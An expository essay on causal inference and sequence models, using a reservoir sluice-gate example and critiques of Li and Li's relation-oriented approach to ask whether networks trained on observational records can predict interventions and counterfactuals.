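# Can sequence models trained on observational data predict interventions and counterfactuals?

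## Observation, intervention and counterfactuals in sequence data

A sequence model is a statistical model that takes an ordered record of the past and predicts the next entries or a later outcome. The record may be a text, a patient's chart, the hourly load on a power grid or the log of a reservoir. Most sequence models in current use are neural networks. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of recorded history, compares the network's prediction with what followed, and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. With a large enough record, this moves the predictions towards the recorded frequencies, so the network gives a good estimate of what tends to follow what.

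People who use forecasts often want to know how an action would change the outcome. A doctor who has a forecast of a patient's decline wants to know what a drug would do to it. A reservoir manager wants to know whether opening the gates tonight would lower the risk of a flood. These are causal questions, and researchers disagree about whether a model fitted to records of what happened can answer them. Some think the obstacle is the design of the network, especially in recurrent networks. Others think the design hardly matters because the limit comes from the data. A more optimistic group holds that good records are enough under assumptions that can be stated explicitly, and some go further, arguing that a model can learn about causes from prediction alone. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the networks handle the past and a precise account of how a prediction differs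 from a causal claim.

### How the networks carry the past

A recurrent network reads the record one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step it computes a new state from the old state and the newest entry. In the Elman network, one of the simplest designs, the rule is

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the entry at step t, hₜ₋₁ is the state left over from the steps before, W, V and b are weights that training adjusts, and tanh is a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The prediction for the next step is a further function of hₜ alone. Anything in the past that is to affect the forecast therefore has to pass through hₜ, which Lim and Zohren (2020), in *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, describe as a compact summary of the past. Simple recurrent networks have trouble linking events that lie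 far apart, because the training signal tends to fade or blow up on its way back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this with a second store and a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the store to keep, add to and pass on. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a leaner version of the same idea.

A transformer keeps no running summary of this kind. At step t it goes back over all the entries in its window and forms a weighted sum, an operation called attention:

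cₜ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₜvₜ, with each weight aₛ proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ)

Here vₛ holds content computed from step s, kₛ is a "key" computed from the same step, and qₜ is a "query" computed from the current step. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight, and the weights add up to one. An event five hundred steps back can therefore affect the forecast directly, without being carried through five hundred updates of a hidden state. During training, a mask sets the weights on later steps to zero because the network could otherwise copy the answer from them. A transformer stacks many such layers, usually with a feedforward network after each.

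Either kind of network can forecast several steps ahead with a rollout, in which it predicts one step, takes that prediction as the next input, and repeats.

Neither formula has a term for how an entry came about. If a reservoir's log contains the entry "gates open", the weights process it the same way whether an operator opened the gates because a storm was coming or a researcher opened them on a coin toss. This doesn't harm prediction as long as the future resembles the record, but the difference between the two cases is decisive for causal questions.

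### Structural causal models and do(X = x)

The standard way to make that difference precise is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients: a set of background variables, a set of variables of interest, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function has the form

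vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

so that the value of variable i comes from its direct causes paᵢ (its "parents") and from background noise uᵢ. The arrow matters, because it marks an assignment that runs one way only: changing a parent changes vᵢ, while overwriting vᵢ leaves the parents as they were. Two functions may share a noise term, and in this way the definition makes room for a hidden common cause.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally produces X with the constant x. The other functions and the noise distribution stay the same. A dice game from the same chapter illustrates this. Someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum X and their difference Y. If you learn that the sum is 2, you know that both dice show one, so the difference is 0. If the person instead reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, which is do(X = 2), the chance that the difference is 0 goes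 back to one in six, because the reported sum no longer depends on the dice.

In a time series, each variable has a value at every step. *DoFlow* (Wu, Xie and Qiu, 2025) lets the value of variable i at time t depend on that variable's own past, the past of its parents, and fresh noise. An intervention can then last for several steps. *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026) generates simulated systems, and in one setting it holds a treatment constant over a window of time. The outcome leaves its undisturbed path during the window and drifts back afterwards, as the effect of the intervention fades. The term "interventional dynamics" refers to how a system evolves after someone sets one of its variables.

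With these definitions Pearl sorts questions into three levels:

- **Association**, P(y | x): how likely is y among the cases in which x occurs?
- **Intervention**, P(y | do(x)): how likely is y if someone makes x the case?
- **Counterfactual**: given that x′ and y′ in fact happened, how likely is it that y would have happened had x been the case instead?

A structural causal model, once fully specified, fixes the answers at all three levels. A set of records by itself supplies only the associations.

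### The sluice gates

A small invented example shows how far the levels can come apart. Each evening the operators of a reservoir receive a storm forecast, which is bad half the time. When it is bad they open the sluice gates with probability 0.9, and when it is good with probability 0.1. With a bad forecast the risk of a flood is 0.6 if the gates are closed and 0.3 if they are open. With a good forecast it is 0.2 closed and 0.1 open. Opening the gates therefore halves the risk in either kind of weather. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

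| Storm forecast | Gates | Days | Floods | Flood risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Open | 450 | 135 | 30% |
| Bad | Closed | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Good | Open | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Good | Closed | 450 | 90 | 20% |

The reservoir's log, however, records gate positions and floods but not the forecast. Of the 500 days with open gates, 140 (28%) ended in a flood, compared with 120 of the 500 days with closed gates (24%), so opening the gates appears to increase the risk of flooding slightly.

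The interventional answer comes from replacing the operators' rule with a fixed setting. If somebody opens the gates every evening regardless of the forecast, half the days are still bad and half are still good, so

P(flood | do(open)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20

P(flood | do(closed)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

Compare the first line with the figure from the log:

P(flood | open) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28

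The two sums use the same flood risks and differ only in their weights. Nine in ten of the days on which operators chose to open the gates had a bad forecast, compared with half of all days. The forecast is a hidden common cause that affects both the operators' decision and the flood risk, so the log mixes its influence with the effect of the gates.

A sequence model trained on this log will predict a flood with probability 28% after "gates open" and 24% after "gates closed". Those predictions are right for someone who sees the gate position and wants to know whether to move their car, since open gates are a sign that a storm is coming. But they would badly mislead a manager deciding whether to open the gates. Under the operators' existing practice, floods occur on 26% of days. A manager who mistook the model's predictions for the effects of opening and closing the gates would keep them shut,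 raising the flood rate to 40%. Opening them every night would lower it to 20%.

The result is the same for an LSTM or a transformer, because 28% and 24% minimize error on the log for any model. A longer history doesn't help if each day's forecast is independent of the previous day's, but it could help if the forecast left traces in the log, such as in rainfall readings. If the operators had recorded the forecast itself, one could calculate the 20% and the 40% from the records.

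Hidden causes can also make a treatment that is harmful on average look beneficial. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and a drug helps those patients while harming the rest. Doctors cannot observe the resistance, but they usually prescribe the drug when they see a symptom that only resistant patients develop. The records show 74% survival among the treated and 32% among the untreated. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone were given the drug and 40% if nobody were. The records are misleading because doctors tended to give the drug to the patients it helps.

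### Forecasting an action and reopening a past case

The two causal levels are easy to confuse because both concern "what if" questions. An interventional forecast predicts what will happen if we carry out a plan, given the history so far. In Wu and colleagues' example, a hydropower operator specifies a schedule for the turbine controls and wants to know how the downstream signals will develop. The forecast is the distribution of the future given the observed past and do(plan). A unit-level counterfactual concerns a case whose outcome has already been observed. In their example, a patient's treatment and outcome are both on record, and the question is whether the same patient would have done better on another dosing schedule. The distribution now conditions on the observed past, the alternative plan, and what actually happened after the decision.

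That last piece of information is useful because it contains information about the noise. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) breaks the calculation into three steps and applies it to the equation y = βx + u, where u is the noise. If β = 2, and x was 3 and y was 7 in a past case, the first step, noise abduction, infers that u was 7 − 6 = 1. The second step, intervention, sets x to a new value, such as 5. The third step, prediction, keeps the inferred noise and gives y = 10 + 1 = 11. An interventional forecast for a new case with x = 5 would instead be 10 plus a new, unknown draw of noise. Thumm and colleagues build the same distinction into their simulator. For an interventional target, it draws new noise, so the simulated run differs from the observed run from the start. For a counterfactual, it reuses the observed run's noise, so the two runs are identical until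 the intervention.

We can recover the noise exactly in the linear equation, but not in the sluice gate example. Suppose the river flooded on a day when the gates were closed. The table is no longer enough to determine whether it would also have flooded with the gates open, because that depends on how the noise enters the flood equation. One possibility is that each day has an unrecorded river condition u, a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and that the river floods whenever u is below the risk in the table. Opening the gates can then prevent floods but never cause them. Given a flood with the gates closed, the probability that it would have happened anyway is 0.3/0.6 in bad weather and 0.1/0.2 in good weather, which is one half in both cases.

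But opening the gates might also cause floods, by sending water downstream on days when the river there is already full. Suppose that with closed gates a flood occurs when u is below the risk, as before, and that with open gates it occurs when u is above one minus the risk. Every row of the table stays the same, as do the 20% and the 40%. But no day that flooded with closed gates would have flooded with open ones, so the answer drops from one half to zero. We could not distinguish these two rivers with any log or any experiment on the gates, however large. Bareinboim and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a patient took a treatment and died. Both of their models give the same results for all records and all trials, but in one the patient would certainly have died without the treatment too, and in the other the patient would certainly have lived.

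Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, offer a workable test for telling interventional questions from counterfactual ones. A question is interventional if the answer depends only on how outcomes are distributed under each action taken separately, and randomising the action is enough to answer it. It is counterfactual if the answer depends on how the outcomes under different actions are related in the same unit, and randomisation alone is not enough. A trial of the sluice gates would establish that opening them lowers the chance of a flood by 20 percentage points, but not whether it averts a flood on 20% of days and never causes one, or averts one on 40% of days and causes one on another 20%. Wu and Wang warn against using a population average to support a claim about an individual. They also note that interventional questions are typically about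 the future and counterfactual ones about the past.

Medical statisticians use the words differently. In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) use "counterfactual prediction" to mean a prediction under a hypothetical intervention. They estimate E[Yᵃ | X], the average outcome among people with characteristics X if everyone received treatment a. Their example is a model of heart-disease risk for people who take no statins, built from data in which some participants did start taking them. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) consider the same kind of quantity, the risk of an event within a given time if a patient follows a stated treatment strategy. They list "counterfactual prediction" as one of several names for the task but prefer "prediction under interventions". The same usage appears in work on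 neural networks for patient records. *Causal Contrastive Learning for Counterfactual Regression Over Time* (2024) estimates the expected outcome under a planned sequence of treatments, given the history so far, and calls this counterfactual regression. Lim and Zohren use "counterfactual" for both looking back and planning ahead.

All three medical targets are interventional forecasts, and none involves recovering the noise in one patient's past. So when a paper reports that a recurrent network makes accurate counterfactual predictions about patients, it usually means that the network forecasts well under a chosen treatment. That is a substantial claim, but a much weaker one than saying what would have happened to a particular patient who died if they had been treated differently.

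### Three senses of "represent"

Arguments about whether a network can "represent" an intervention often stall because the word covers three different properties.

One question is about expressive power, meaning whether any setting of the network's weights gives the right causal answers. For suitable designs, such a setting exists. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues define a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose functions are feedforward neural networks and whose noise is uniform between 0 and 1. They prove that for any structural causal model over variables with finitely many values, some neural causal model matches it on observations, interventions and counterfactuals. They add that many other kinds of neural network lack this property, so making a network larger does not guarantee it.

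Training on the data may not lead the network to that setting. When the log omits the forecast, at least two settings of the weights in a neural causal model fit it perfectly. One reproduces the true system, including the hidden forecast, and gives 20% and 40% for open and closed gates. Another has no hidden cause and treats the 28% and 24% as the effects of the gates. Training that rewards only fit does not favor the true one. Xia and colleagues show that this problem is general by extending the causal hierarchy theorem to neural models. The theorem states that data from one level almost never settle questions at a higher level. A proof that a network can express the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the network will give it.

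The remaining sense concerns the interface. To answer a question about do(X = x), a model needs an input that lets a user set X to x. Wu and colleagues object that a standard forecaster returns one fixed forecast for a given past and doesn't let users change the future control plan. Their own system, which takes the causal graph as given, lets the user overwrite any variable at any future step of a rollout, which is known as clamping. The new value then enters the recurrent hidden state and affects later predictions for everything downstream of the clamped variable.

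A model with such an input can still predict the wrong response. A network that takes the gate position as an input can accept "closed" for any evening, but after training on the log it will return 24% where the true answer is 40%. The response can be wrong even without hidden causes. In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) took series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks and imposed known effects of certain inputs on a target. Each model received a history in which those inputs had changed, and had to forecast the target under one more change. The score was the improvement over a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Models scored between 48% and 85% when the new change repeated an earlier one, but between −7% and 50% when it pushed the inputs beyond the range in the history. The effects were the same in both tests, so the drop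 reflects how poorly the models extrapolated from what they had learned.

In that benchmark, the user can set only the inputs. Ashok and colleagues state in a footnote that nobody intervenes on the target, and many forecasting systems have the same restriction. In the reservoir example, such a system would be a network that takes the gate position as input and outputs the probability of a flood. A user can enter do(gates = open) in this network. But suppose volunteers with sandbags keep the water out whatever the gates do, and the town's residents want to know how this will affect their roads and harvest. That requires do(flood = no), which the user can't enter because the flood is only an output, and the network has no later variables that the change could affect.

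## The argument that recurrent networks treat the outcome only as an endpoint

Some researchers think recurrent networks typically offer no way to set an outcome such as the flood. Li and Li (2023), in *Relation-Oriented*, argue that these networks can follow how a cause unfolds over time but reduce its effect to a single value, at a time point the modeller chose in advance. They see this as one reason why deep learning has had less success with causal questions than with images or games. In their last revision, from February 2024, they call their approach "relation-first".

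### A storm, a flood and a slow patient

A recurrent network that processes data on a storm hour by hour can learn that a cloudburst raises a river more on soaked ground than on dry ground. Li and Li write this as do(X) → Y, where X is the storm as a process and Y is a state, such as the water level at noon tomorrow. But a flood is also a process. It rises, crests and drains at its own pace, and it does more damage if it crests at high tide. Li and Li want a model to represent such an outcome as do(Y), a process that has its own timing and can interact with other processes.

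In symbols, the usual model has the form

y at step T + m = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_T)

where the modeller fixes the lag m. The form they prefer is {y_τ} = f({xₜ}), in which a whole sequence produces another whole sequence and the effect runs on a separate clock τ. They call such a clock a logical timeline.

The main example is a cholesterol drug whose full effect typically takes 30 days to appear. A younger patient reaches it in 20 days and an older one in 40. If a study measures everybody on day 30, the younger patient has already reached the full effect and the older one only about 75% of it. Suppose that the effect grows evenly until it is complete and then stays level, and that a third of the patients take 20 days, a third 30 and a third 40. The day-30 average is then about 92% of the full effect, although every patient eventually gets all of it. The drug would also look weaker in a clinic with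 mostly older patients than in one with mostly younger patients.

Li and Li then add a side effect to the example. The drug changes another vital sign within 10 days in all patients, and that vital sign also influences cholesterol. A conventional equation would predict cholesterol on day 30 from the drug on day 0 and the vital sign on day 10. For the older patient, this equation combines a main effect that is three quarters complete with a side effect that is on schedule. Li and Li expect more such mismatches as a model includes more causes. They concede that this case may not be much of a problem for a recurrent network, because if the two influences add up, the network can learn each separately. But they think this independence is too strong an assumption in general.

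They state the general position in three lemmas, which work more as definitions than as theorems with proofs:

- Causality is a connection that can link dynamic features of variables, whereas correlation links only features that are not dynamic.
- The temporal dimension is the collection of all possible logical timelines, not a single clock.
- A traditional structural causal model may be biased if dynamics on several timelines confound one another and the data do not show the hierarchy behind them, such as a typical course for the population and a speed for each patient.

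Li and Li also think that the hidden common causes in traditional causal diagrams are often makeshift. In the drug example, they say, a statistician who sees patients deviate from the average adds an unobserved variable for "personal characteristics", when the model has discarded timing information that was in the data.

### How much of this is about recurrent networks

The drug example is a fair warning about fixed measurement times, but a structural causal model can express it without difficulty. Let t be the number of days since the patient started the drug and u the number of days that this patient needs. The equation

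Yₜ ← min(1, t/u)

gives the right course for all three patients. Here u is ordinary background noise. It is not a hidden common cause, because it affects how quickly the drug works but not who takes it. A randomised trial that measured everyone on day 30 would get the average day-30 effect exactly right. The error comes from reading that average as the final effect, or as the effect on a particular patient. The variable u would become a hidden common cause only if, for instance, doctors preferred to prescribe the drug to people who respond quickly.

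In the opposite case, the sluice gates, each evening is a single step and nothing unfolds over several days, yet the hidden storm forecast still distorts the apparent effect of the gates. Modelling the timing more carefully would not remove that distortion. So hidden common causes are not, in general, a stand-in for dynamics that the modeller overlooked.

The outcome in a causal question can also be the whole path Y₁, …, Y₄₀, or the waiting time until the drug has its full effect, rather than one value at one time. P(outcome | do(drug)) has its usual meaning in either case. A recurrent network can produce such outcomes by outputting forty values, running a rollout, or returning a distribution over waiting times, and continuous-time treatment models don't use a fixed daily grid. Li and Li grant that a recurrent network can potentially capture both the population's typical course and each individual's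 speed, but they say that nothing makes the network keep the two apart.

That reservation is partly justified. A network trained to minimize squared error on each day will predict the average curve for a new patient if it has no information about that patient. For the three groups above, that curve reaches 72% of the full effect on day 20, 92% on day 30 and 100% on day 40, and no patient follows it. More information about the patient solves the problem in this example. After ten days the three groups have reached 50%, 33% and 25% of the full effect, so a network given those ten days of data can distinguish them and forecast the rest of each course. Li and Li suggest using an identifier such as a patient number to pick out the individual course, which helps with patients already in the records but not with new ones.

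### Two meanings of do

The larger difficulty is the notation. In Pearl's framework, do(X = x) replaces the equation that normally produces X. Li and Li define do(xₜ) as the pair of consecutive values xₜ and xₜ₊₁, which they call an instantaneous event, and add up such events over time to build the cause. In this sense, do(X) means that X is changing, or that its changes matter for what follows. In the drug example, they use the symbol more conventionally, and do(A) marks the day a patient first takes the drug. But the claim that recurrent networks capture do(X) → Y depends on the broader sense.

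The reservoir's log records many evenings when the gates go from closed to open. Each change is a do(gates) in Li and Li's sense, whatever led the operators to open the gates. A network could learn perfectly how these changes relate to floods and still give a manager the log's misleading figures. It can therefore capture the dynamics of a cause without capturing its effect. The phrase "recurrent networks model do(X) → Y" means only that the networks make good use of a sequence, though it sounds like a concession that they get interventions on X right.

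Li and Li's distinction between causality and correlation has a similar gap. A barometer falls for hours before a storm, and the needle's movement over that time helps predict how the wind will change. Both are dynamic, so the connection between them meets the first lemma's description of causality, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Li and Li would reply that the direction and meaning of a link come from human knowledge. They point out that a model predicting Y from X and a model predicting X from Y both draw on the same joint distribution, so the fitting procedure doesn't determine which variable is the cause. This is correct, and Pearl would agree that the knowledge has to come from outside the records. But it means that Li and Li's models are causal because of this outside knowledge, not because of how they treat time.

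### Relation-indexed representations

Li and Li propose Relation-Indexed Representation Learning. A "relation" here is a causal link between two recorded variables, such as snowpack and runoff, not a relation between objects like those that object-based models learn. The method builds a separate component of the effect Y for each cause, rather than a single representation of Y. Each component contains the part of Y's behaviour that its cause can account for.

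The building block is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns data into a code and a decoder turns the code back into data. Each variable gets its own. Autoencoders usually compress, but Li and Li need codes with enough room to hold several components, so they first expand the input. The expansion takes two entries of the input at a time and computes

new entry = xⱼ · exp(s(xᵢ)) + t(xᵢ)

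where s and t are simple functions with their own weights. Subtracting t(xᵢ) and dividing by exp(s(xᵢ)) recovers xⱼ, so the step loses nothing and the functions s and t need no inverses of their own.

The method then trains a linking network to predict the effect's code from the cause's code. Training repeats three adjustments. One improves the full prediction from cause data to effect data, and the other two keep each autoencoder reconstructing its own variable accurately. As training continues, the codes move closer together and the linking network learns to account for the remaining difference. The linking network is itself recurrent, so Li and Li are proposing a different structure around recurrence rather than a replacement for it.

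When a variable has several causes or passes an influence on to another variable, the method stacks further layers. For a chain X → Y → Z, a user can start from X and have the model generate Y and then Z, or start from Y and have it generate only Z. This is the most useful feature of the proposal for causal questions, because it lets the user supply Y as an input.

Finally, a search procedure sets the order in which links are added. It starts from variables without causes and considers candidate links to the others. For each candidate, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, between the code predicted from the causes and the code obtained from the effect itself. It adds the link that raises the total divergence least, or lowers it most, and then recalculates the candidates affected by the new link. Li and Li interpret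 a low divergence as a strong causal relationship, but it shows only that the supposed cause predicts the effect well, as the barometer also would.

### Sixty simulated years of a river

Li and Li tested the method on data from the Soil and Water Assessment Tool, a hydrological simulator built from physical modules. They simulated 60 years of daily data for a headwater of the Root River in southeastern Minnesota. The ten variables include two sets of weather conditions, and the simulator's causal graph connects them through 16 links. Water reaches the stream quickly over the surface, more slowly through the soil as lateral flow, and most slowly through the ground as baseflow.

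The table gives root mean square errors on normalized data for the eight variables that have causes in the graph. The standard deviation is a rough baseline, because always forecasting the mean would give an error of about that size.

| Variable | Standard deviation | Error when rebuilt from its own code | Error when predicted from its causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 1.00 | 0.037 | 0.175 |
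| Snowpack | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| Soil water | 1.00 | 0.058 | 0.783 |
| Aquifer | 0.90 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
| Surface runoff | 1.11 | 0.045 | 0.172 |
| Lateral flow | 1.02 | 0.045 | 0.356 |
| Baseflow | 0.61 | 0.035 | 0.116 |
| Streamflow | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The autoencoders reconstruct every variable well except the aquifer, which Li and Li suspect is closer to noise than to meaningful data in this simulation. Predictions from causes are excellent for streamflow, which the three flows feed directly, but poor for soil water. Combining causes often improves predictions. For example, predicting surface runoff from evapotranspiration alone gives a divergence of 11.6, and adding snowpack and soil water lowers it to 8.1.

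The search recovered the 16 links of the simulator's graph in an order that matches the importance of the routes into the stream. It linked surface runoff to streamflow in the sixth round, lateral flow in the eighth and baseflow in the fifteenth. But the measure ranks links better than it separates real links from false ones. Adding lateral flow and baseflow as causes of streamflow raised the divergence slightly, from 5.29 to 5.53, although both feed the stream.

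For comparison, Li and Li ran Fast Greedy Equivalence Search (FGES), an established algorithm for finding a causal graph in a table of data. They specified which variables could not come before which others, and repeated the search with six statistical tests, all of which gave identical results. FGES did poorly, and among other mistakes it drew links from surface runoff to lateral flow that the simulator doesn't contain. But its task was different, because it had to connect the individual measurements within each variable, whereas Li and Li's method treated each variable as a block. The failure of FGES suggests that the dataset is hard for conventional causal discovery, but it has little bearing on recurrent networks.

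FGES is the only outside method in the comparison. Li and Li mention that hydrologists already favour recurrent networks for predicting streamflow, but they do not report results for an LSTM trained on the same 60 years, which would have been the natural baseline. The experiment also does not include an intervention. A simulator would make one possible, for instance by holding soil water at a fixed level for a month and checking whether the model predicts what the stream does. The tests compare the model's output with the undisturbed series and its links with the known graph.

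Li and Li acknowledge the most serious limitation themselves. They gave the model ten time steps of each cause but only one of each effect. They call this "an initial oversight" and say that the recurrent pattern had limited their own vision when they designed the experiment. With an effect window of one step, every outcome in the test is an endpoint, as in the models they criticize, so the experiment did not test their claim that the method captures outcomes as processes. They add that the method struggles with chains such as X → Y → Z, because Y has lost its dynamics by the time the model passes it on. The river contains such a chain, from soil water through the aquifer and baseflow to the stream. The method was therefore weak at predicting Z from Y, the ability that would have set it apart from a network with a fixed output.

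They also acknowledge that the simulator runs all its processes on a single clock, so it can't show how dynamics on different timelines interact. Clinical records would be a better test, but they had no access to any. The experiment shows that the architecture is trainable and finds sensible predictive structure in a simulated river. It gives no evidence that recurrent networks fail to find such structure, or that the new method answers causal questions recurrent networks can't.

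### Setting an outcome that nobody controls

A network that only outputs Y can't predict what follows from setting Y. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the experiment or on the unusual meaning of do. It applies equally to a transformer with the same inputs and outputs, but not in the same way to a recurrent network that takes Y back as an input for later steps.

Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives a reason to think the restriction matters even though outcomes are not things people do. His examples are variables such as cholesterol level and obesity, which no experimenter can set directly. Critics had said that do(cholesterol = x) is meaningless because no action corresponds to it. Pearl replies that do is defined for any variable in a causal model, whether or not anybody can carry out the intervention, and that the result is useful to people who can only act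 on other variables.

Floods are a good case. Suppose that the town's harvest fails with probability 0.5 if there is a flood and 0.1 if there isn't, that the gates affect the harvest only through floods, and that nothing hidden affects both floods and harvests. Under these conditions Pearl's formula for a chain of causes gives

P(failure | do(gates)) = P(flood | do(gates)) × P(failure | do(flood)) + P(no flood | do(gates)) × P(failure | do(no flood))

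The probability of a failed harvest is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 with the gates open every night, and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 with them closed. A network that predicts floods from gate positions gives, at best, the flood probabilities, so calculating the probability of a failed harvest also requires a model that takes flooding as an input.

The effect of an impossible action also sets a limit on the effects of possible ones. If nobody could prevent all floods, the town could still learn from the effect of do(no flood) that flood protection alone can't lower the failure rate below 10%, which would help it decide whether better defences are worth developing. If some scheme lowered the rate to 5%, part of the benefit would have to come from a side effect, such as better drainage of the fields. And if floods made no difference to the harvest, the town would know without further study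 that no gate schedule could protect the harvest by preventing floods.

Pearl also answers the objection that such claims are untestable. An experimenter can't set cholesterol but can randomise a diet, and the causal model predicts the diet's effect. A different result would refute the model. Pearl likens this indirect test to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In the reservoir example, the operators could decide by coin toss whether to open the gates, then compare how often the harvest fails with the predicted rates of 18% and 26%. A match wouldn't prove the model correct, since a wrong model might predict the same two rates.

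Experiments on one variable can even reveal the effect of setting another. For one causal graph, in which a learner has manipulated only Z, Pearl derives

P(y | do(x)) = P(y, x | do(z)) / P(x | do(z))

so the learner can work out the effect of setting X without ever having tried it. The harvest example allows the same calculation. With the gates held open, a flood and a failed harvest occur together with probability 0.10 and a flood occurs with probability 0.20, which gives 0.5 for the failure rate under do(flood). Pearl then shows a slightly different graph in which no algorithm can recover the effect of X from experiments on Z. A learner without a causal model has no way to tell which situation it is in. He applies this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards: trial and error shows it the consequences of the actions it tried, but a prediction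 about an untried action needs a causal model. In that discussion Y stands for a stream of future payoffs, so the standard notation already accommodates outcomes that extend over time.

Pearl concludes that researchers can apply the do-operator to any variable in analysis, though not in the design of experiments. This supports Li and Li's intuition that a model shouldn't permanently label variables as causes or outcomes. Whether a variable is an outcome depends on the question, so the flood is an outcome when we ask about the effect of the gates but a cause when we ask about the harvest.

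### Which actions count as setting the flood

Adding an input for the flood raises another problem, because a user who enters "no flood" has to know which real-world events this stands for. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines this problem for causal Bayesian networks, which resemble structural causal models but use conditional probabilities instead of equations.

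In an introductory dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A also changes to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too and should try again. Eventually he finds an action that makes B equal to 5 and leaves A unchanged, and Sofia says she was right. But she accepted only an action that agreed with her prediction, so her test would have come out the same way if B had caused A.

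Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under the natural rule, an action counts as an intervention on a variable if it changes that variable in the intended way, leaves the other mechanisms alone and creates no new dependencies. It follows that an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention. Every model that fits the observational data is then right about interventions, and no experiment could refute it. Li and Li's definition of do has a similar consequence, because if every recorded change in a variable is a do, a model that fits the record cannot be wrong about interventions.

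The natural rule is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that all seem reasonable:

- An action that produces the distribution of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action doesn't count as two interventions with different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

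They prove that only the circular rule can satisfy all four. A modeller who wants testable predictions therefore has to drop at least one of them, for example by insisting that every action changes only a single variable in the model, or that every intervention completely cuts a variable off from its usual causes. The model can then fail, but it may also fail because of actions that most people would not consider fair tests.

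Their cholesterol example shows how this affects Pearl's argument. Suppose that heart disease rises by 2 units for each unit of LDL cholesterol and falls by 1 unit for each unit of HDL, and that the two kinds vary independently with equal variance in the population. A researcher who records only total cholesterol will find that heart disease rises by half a unit per unit of the total. But raising total cholesterol by one unit through LDL alone raises heart disease by 2 units, while raising it by one unit through HDL alone lowers heart disease by 1 unit. The model gives a definite value for do(total cholesterol), but that value is correct only for actions that change LDL and HDL by equal amounts.

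Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a rule under which only the simplest way of bringing about a change counts as the intervention. Someone who asks what a week of smoking would do to their heart doesn't want a study in which the participants also took up hard exercise. The rule excludes that study because the simplest way to start smoking doesn't include exercise. But the rule needs a measure of simplicity. In one of their examples, a model of the effect of going left or right is valid if the simplest action is the least specific one, but not if it is the shortest walk.

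The town faces this problem as soon as it asks about do(no flood). Volunteers with sandbags, a diversion upstream or a row of pumps could each keep the river out of the streets, but the diversion might also leave the fields without water in August and harm the harvest. Floods also differ from one another. A shallow flood that stays on the fields for two weeks may ruin a crop that would survive a deep one lasting a single night. If the record shows only whether a flood occurred, an action that delays the crest until after the harvest appears to do no good. Li and Li's concern about endpoints is justified in this respect. To answer questions about changing a flood, a model needs a record of the flood's depth and timing, because actions that lead to the same yes-or-no value can have very different effects on the fields.

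## The argument that observational data, not architecture, set the limit

Pearl, Bareinboim and their colleagues argue that the limit comes from observational data, not architecture. Suppose the town rebuilt its network so that a user could enter "no flood", and the log held the full course of every flood. The network's answers about interventions could still be wrong, because many different systems could have produced the same log, and those systems would react differently to an intervention. Changing the architecture would not rule out any of them.

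Xia and colleagues quote Pearl's bluntest version of this claim, that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions". Pearl is referring to systems that have only observational data and no causal model. Much of the disagreement is about what follows when a system has other kinds of data or a causal model.

### Systems that produce the same records

A machine prints a number X, either 0 or 1, and a minute later a number Y. The two always match, and each value comes up half the time. The machine might copy X into Y, or it might toss a hidden coin beforehand and print the result twice. A sequence model trained on the printouts will predict Y from X without error in either case. If somebody forces X to be 1, a machine that copies will always print 1 for Y, but a machine that tosses a coin will do so only half the time, because Y still follows the coin.

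Time order doesn't solve this problem. Causes come before their effects, so the order rules out that Y causes X. But it can't rule out an earlier event that causes both, and X comes before Y whichever way the machine works.

Records can also be ambiguous when nothing is hidden. Let x and y both start at 10 and lose a tenth of their value at every step, so that both run 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on. The variable y follows its own past, but x could follow either of two rules:

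xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ  or  xₜ₊₁ = 0.9yₜ

Since x and y are always equal, the two rules give the same series. But if somebody sets y to 0 when both are at 8.1, the next value of x is 7.29 under one rule and 0 under the other. The record contains no moment at which x and y differ, so it doesn't cover this case. This problem is called lack of support.

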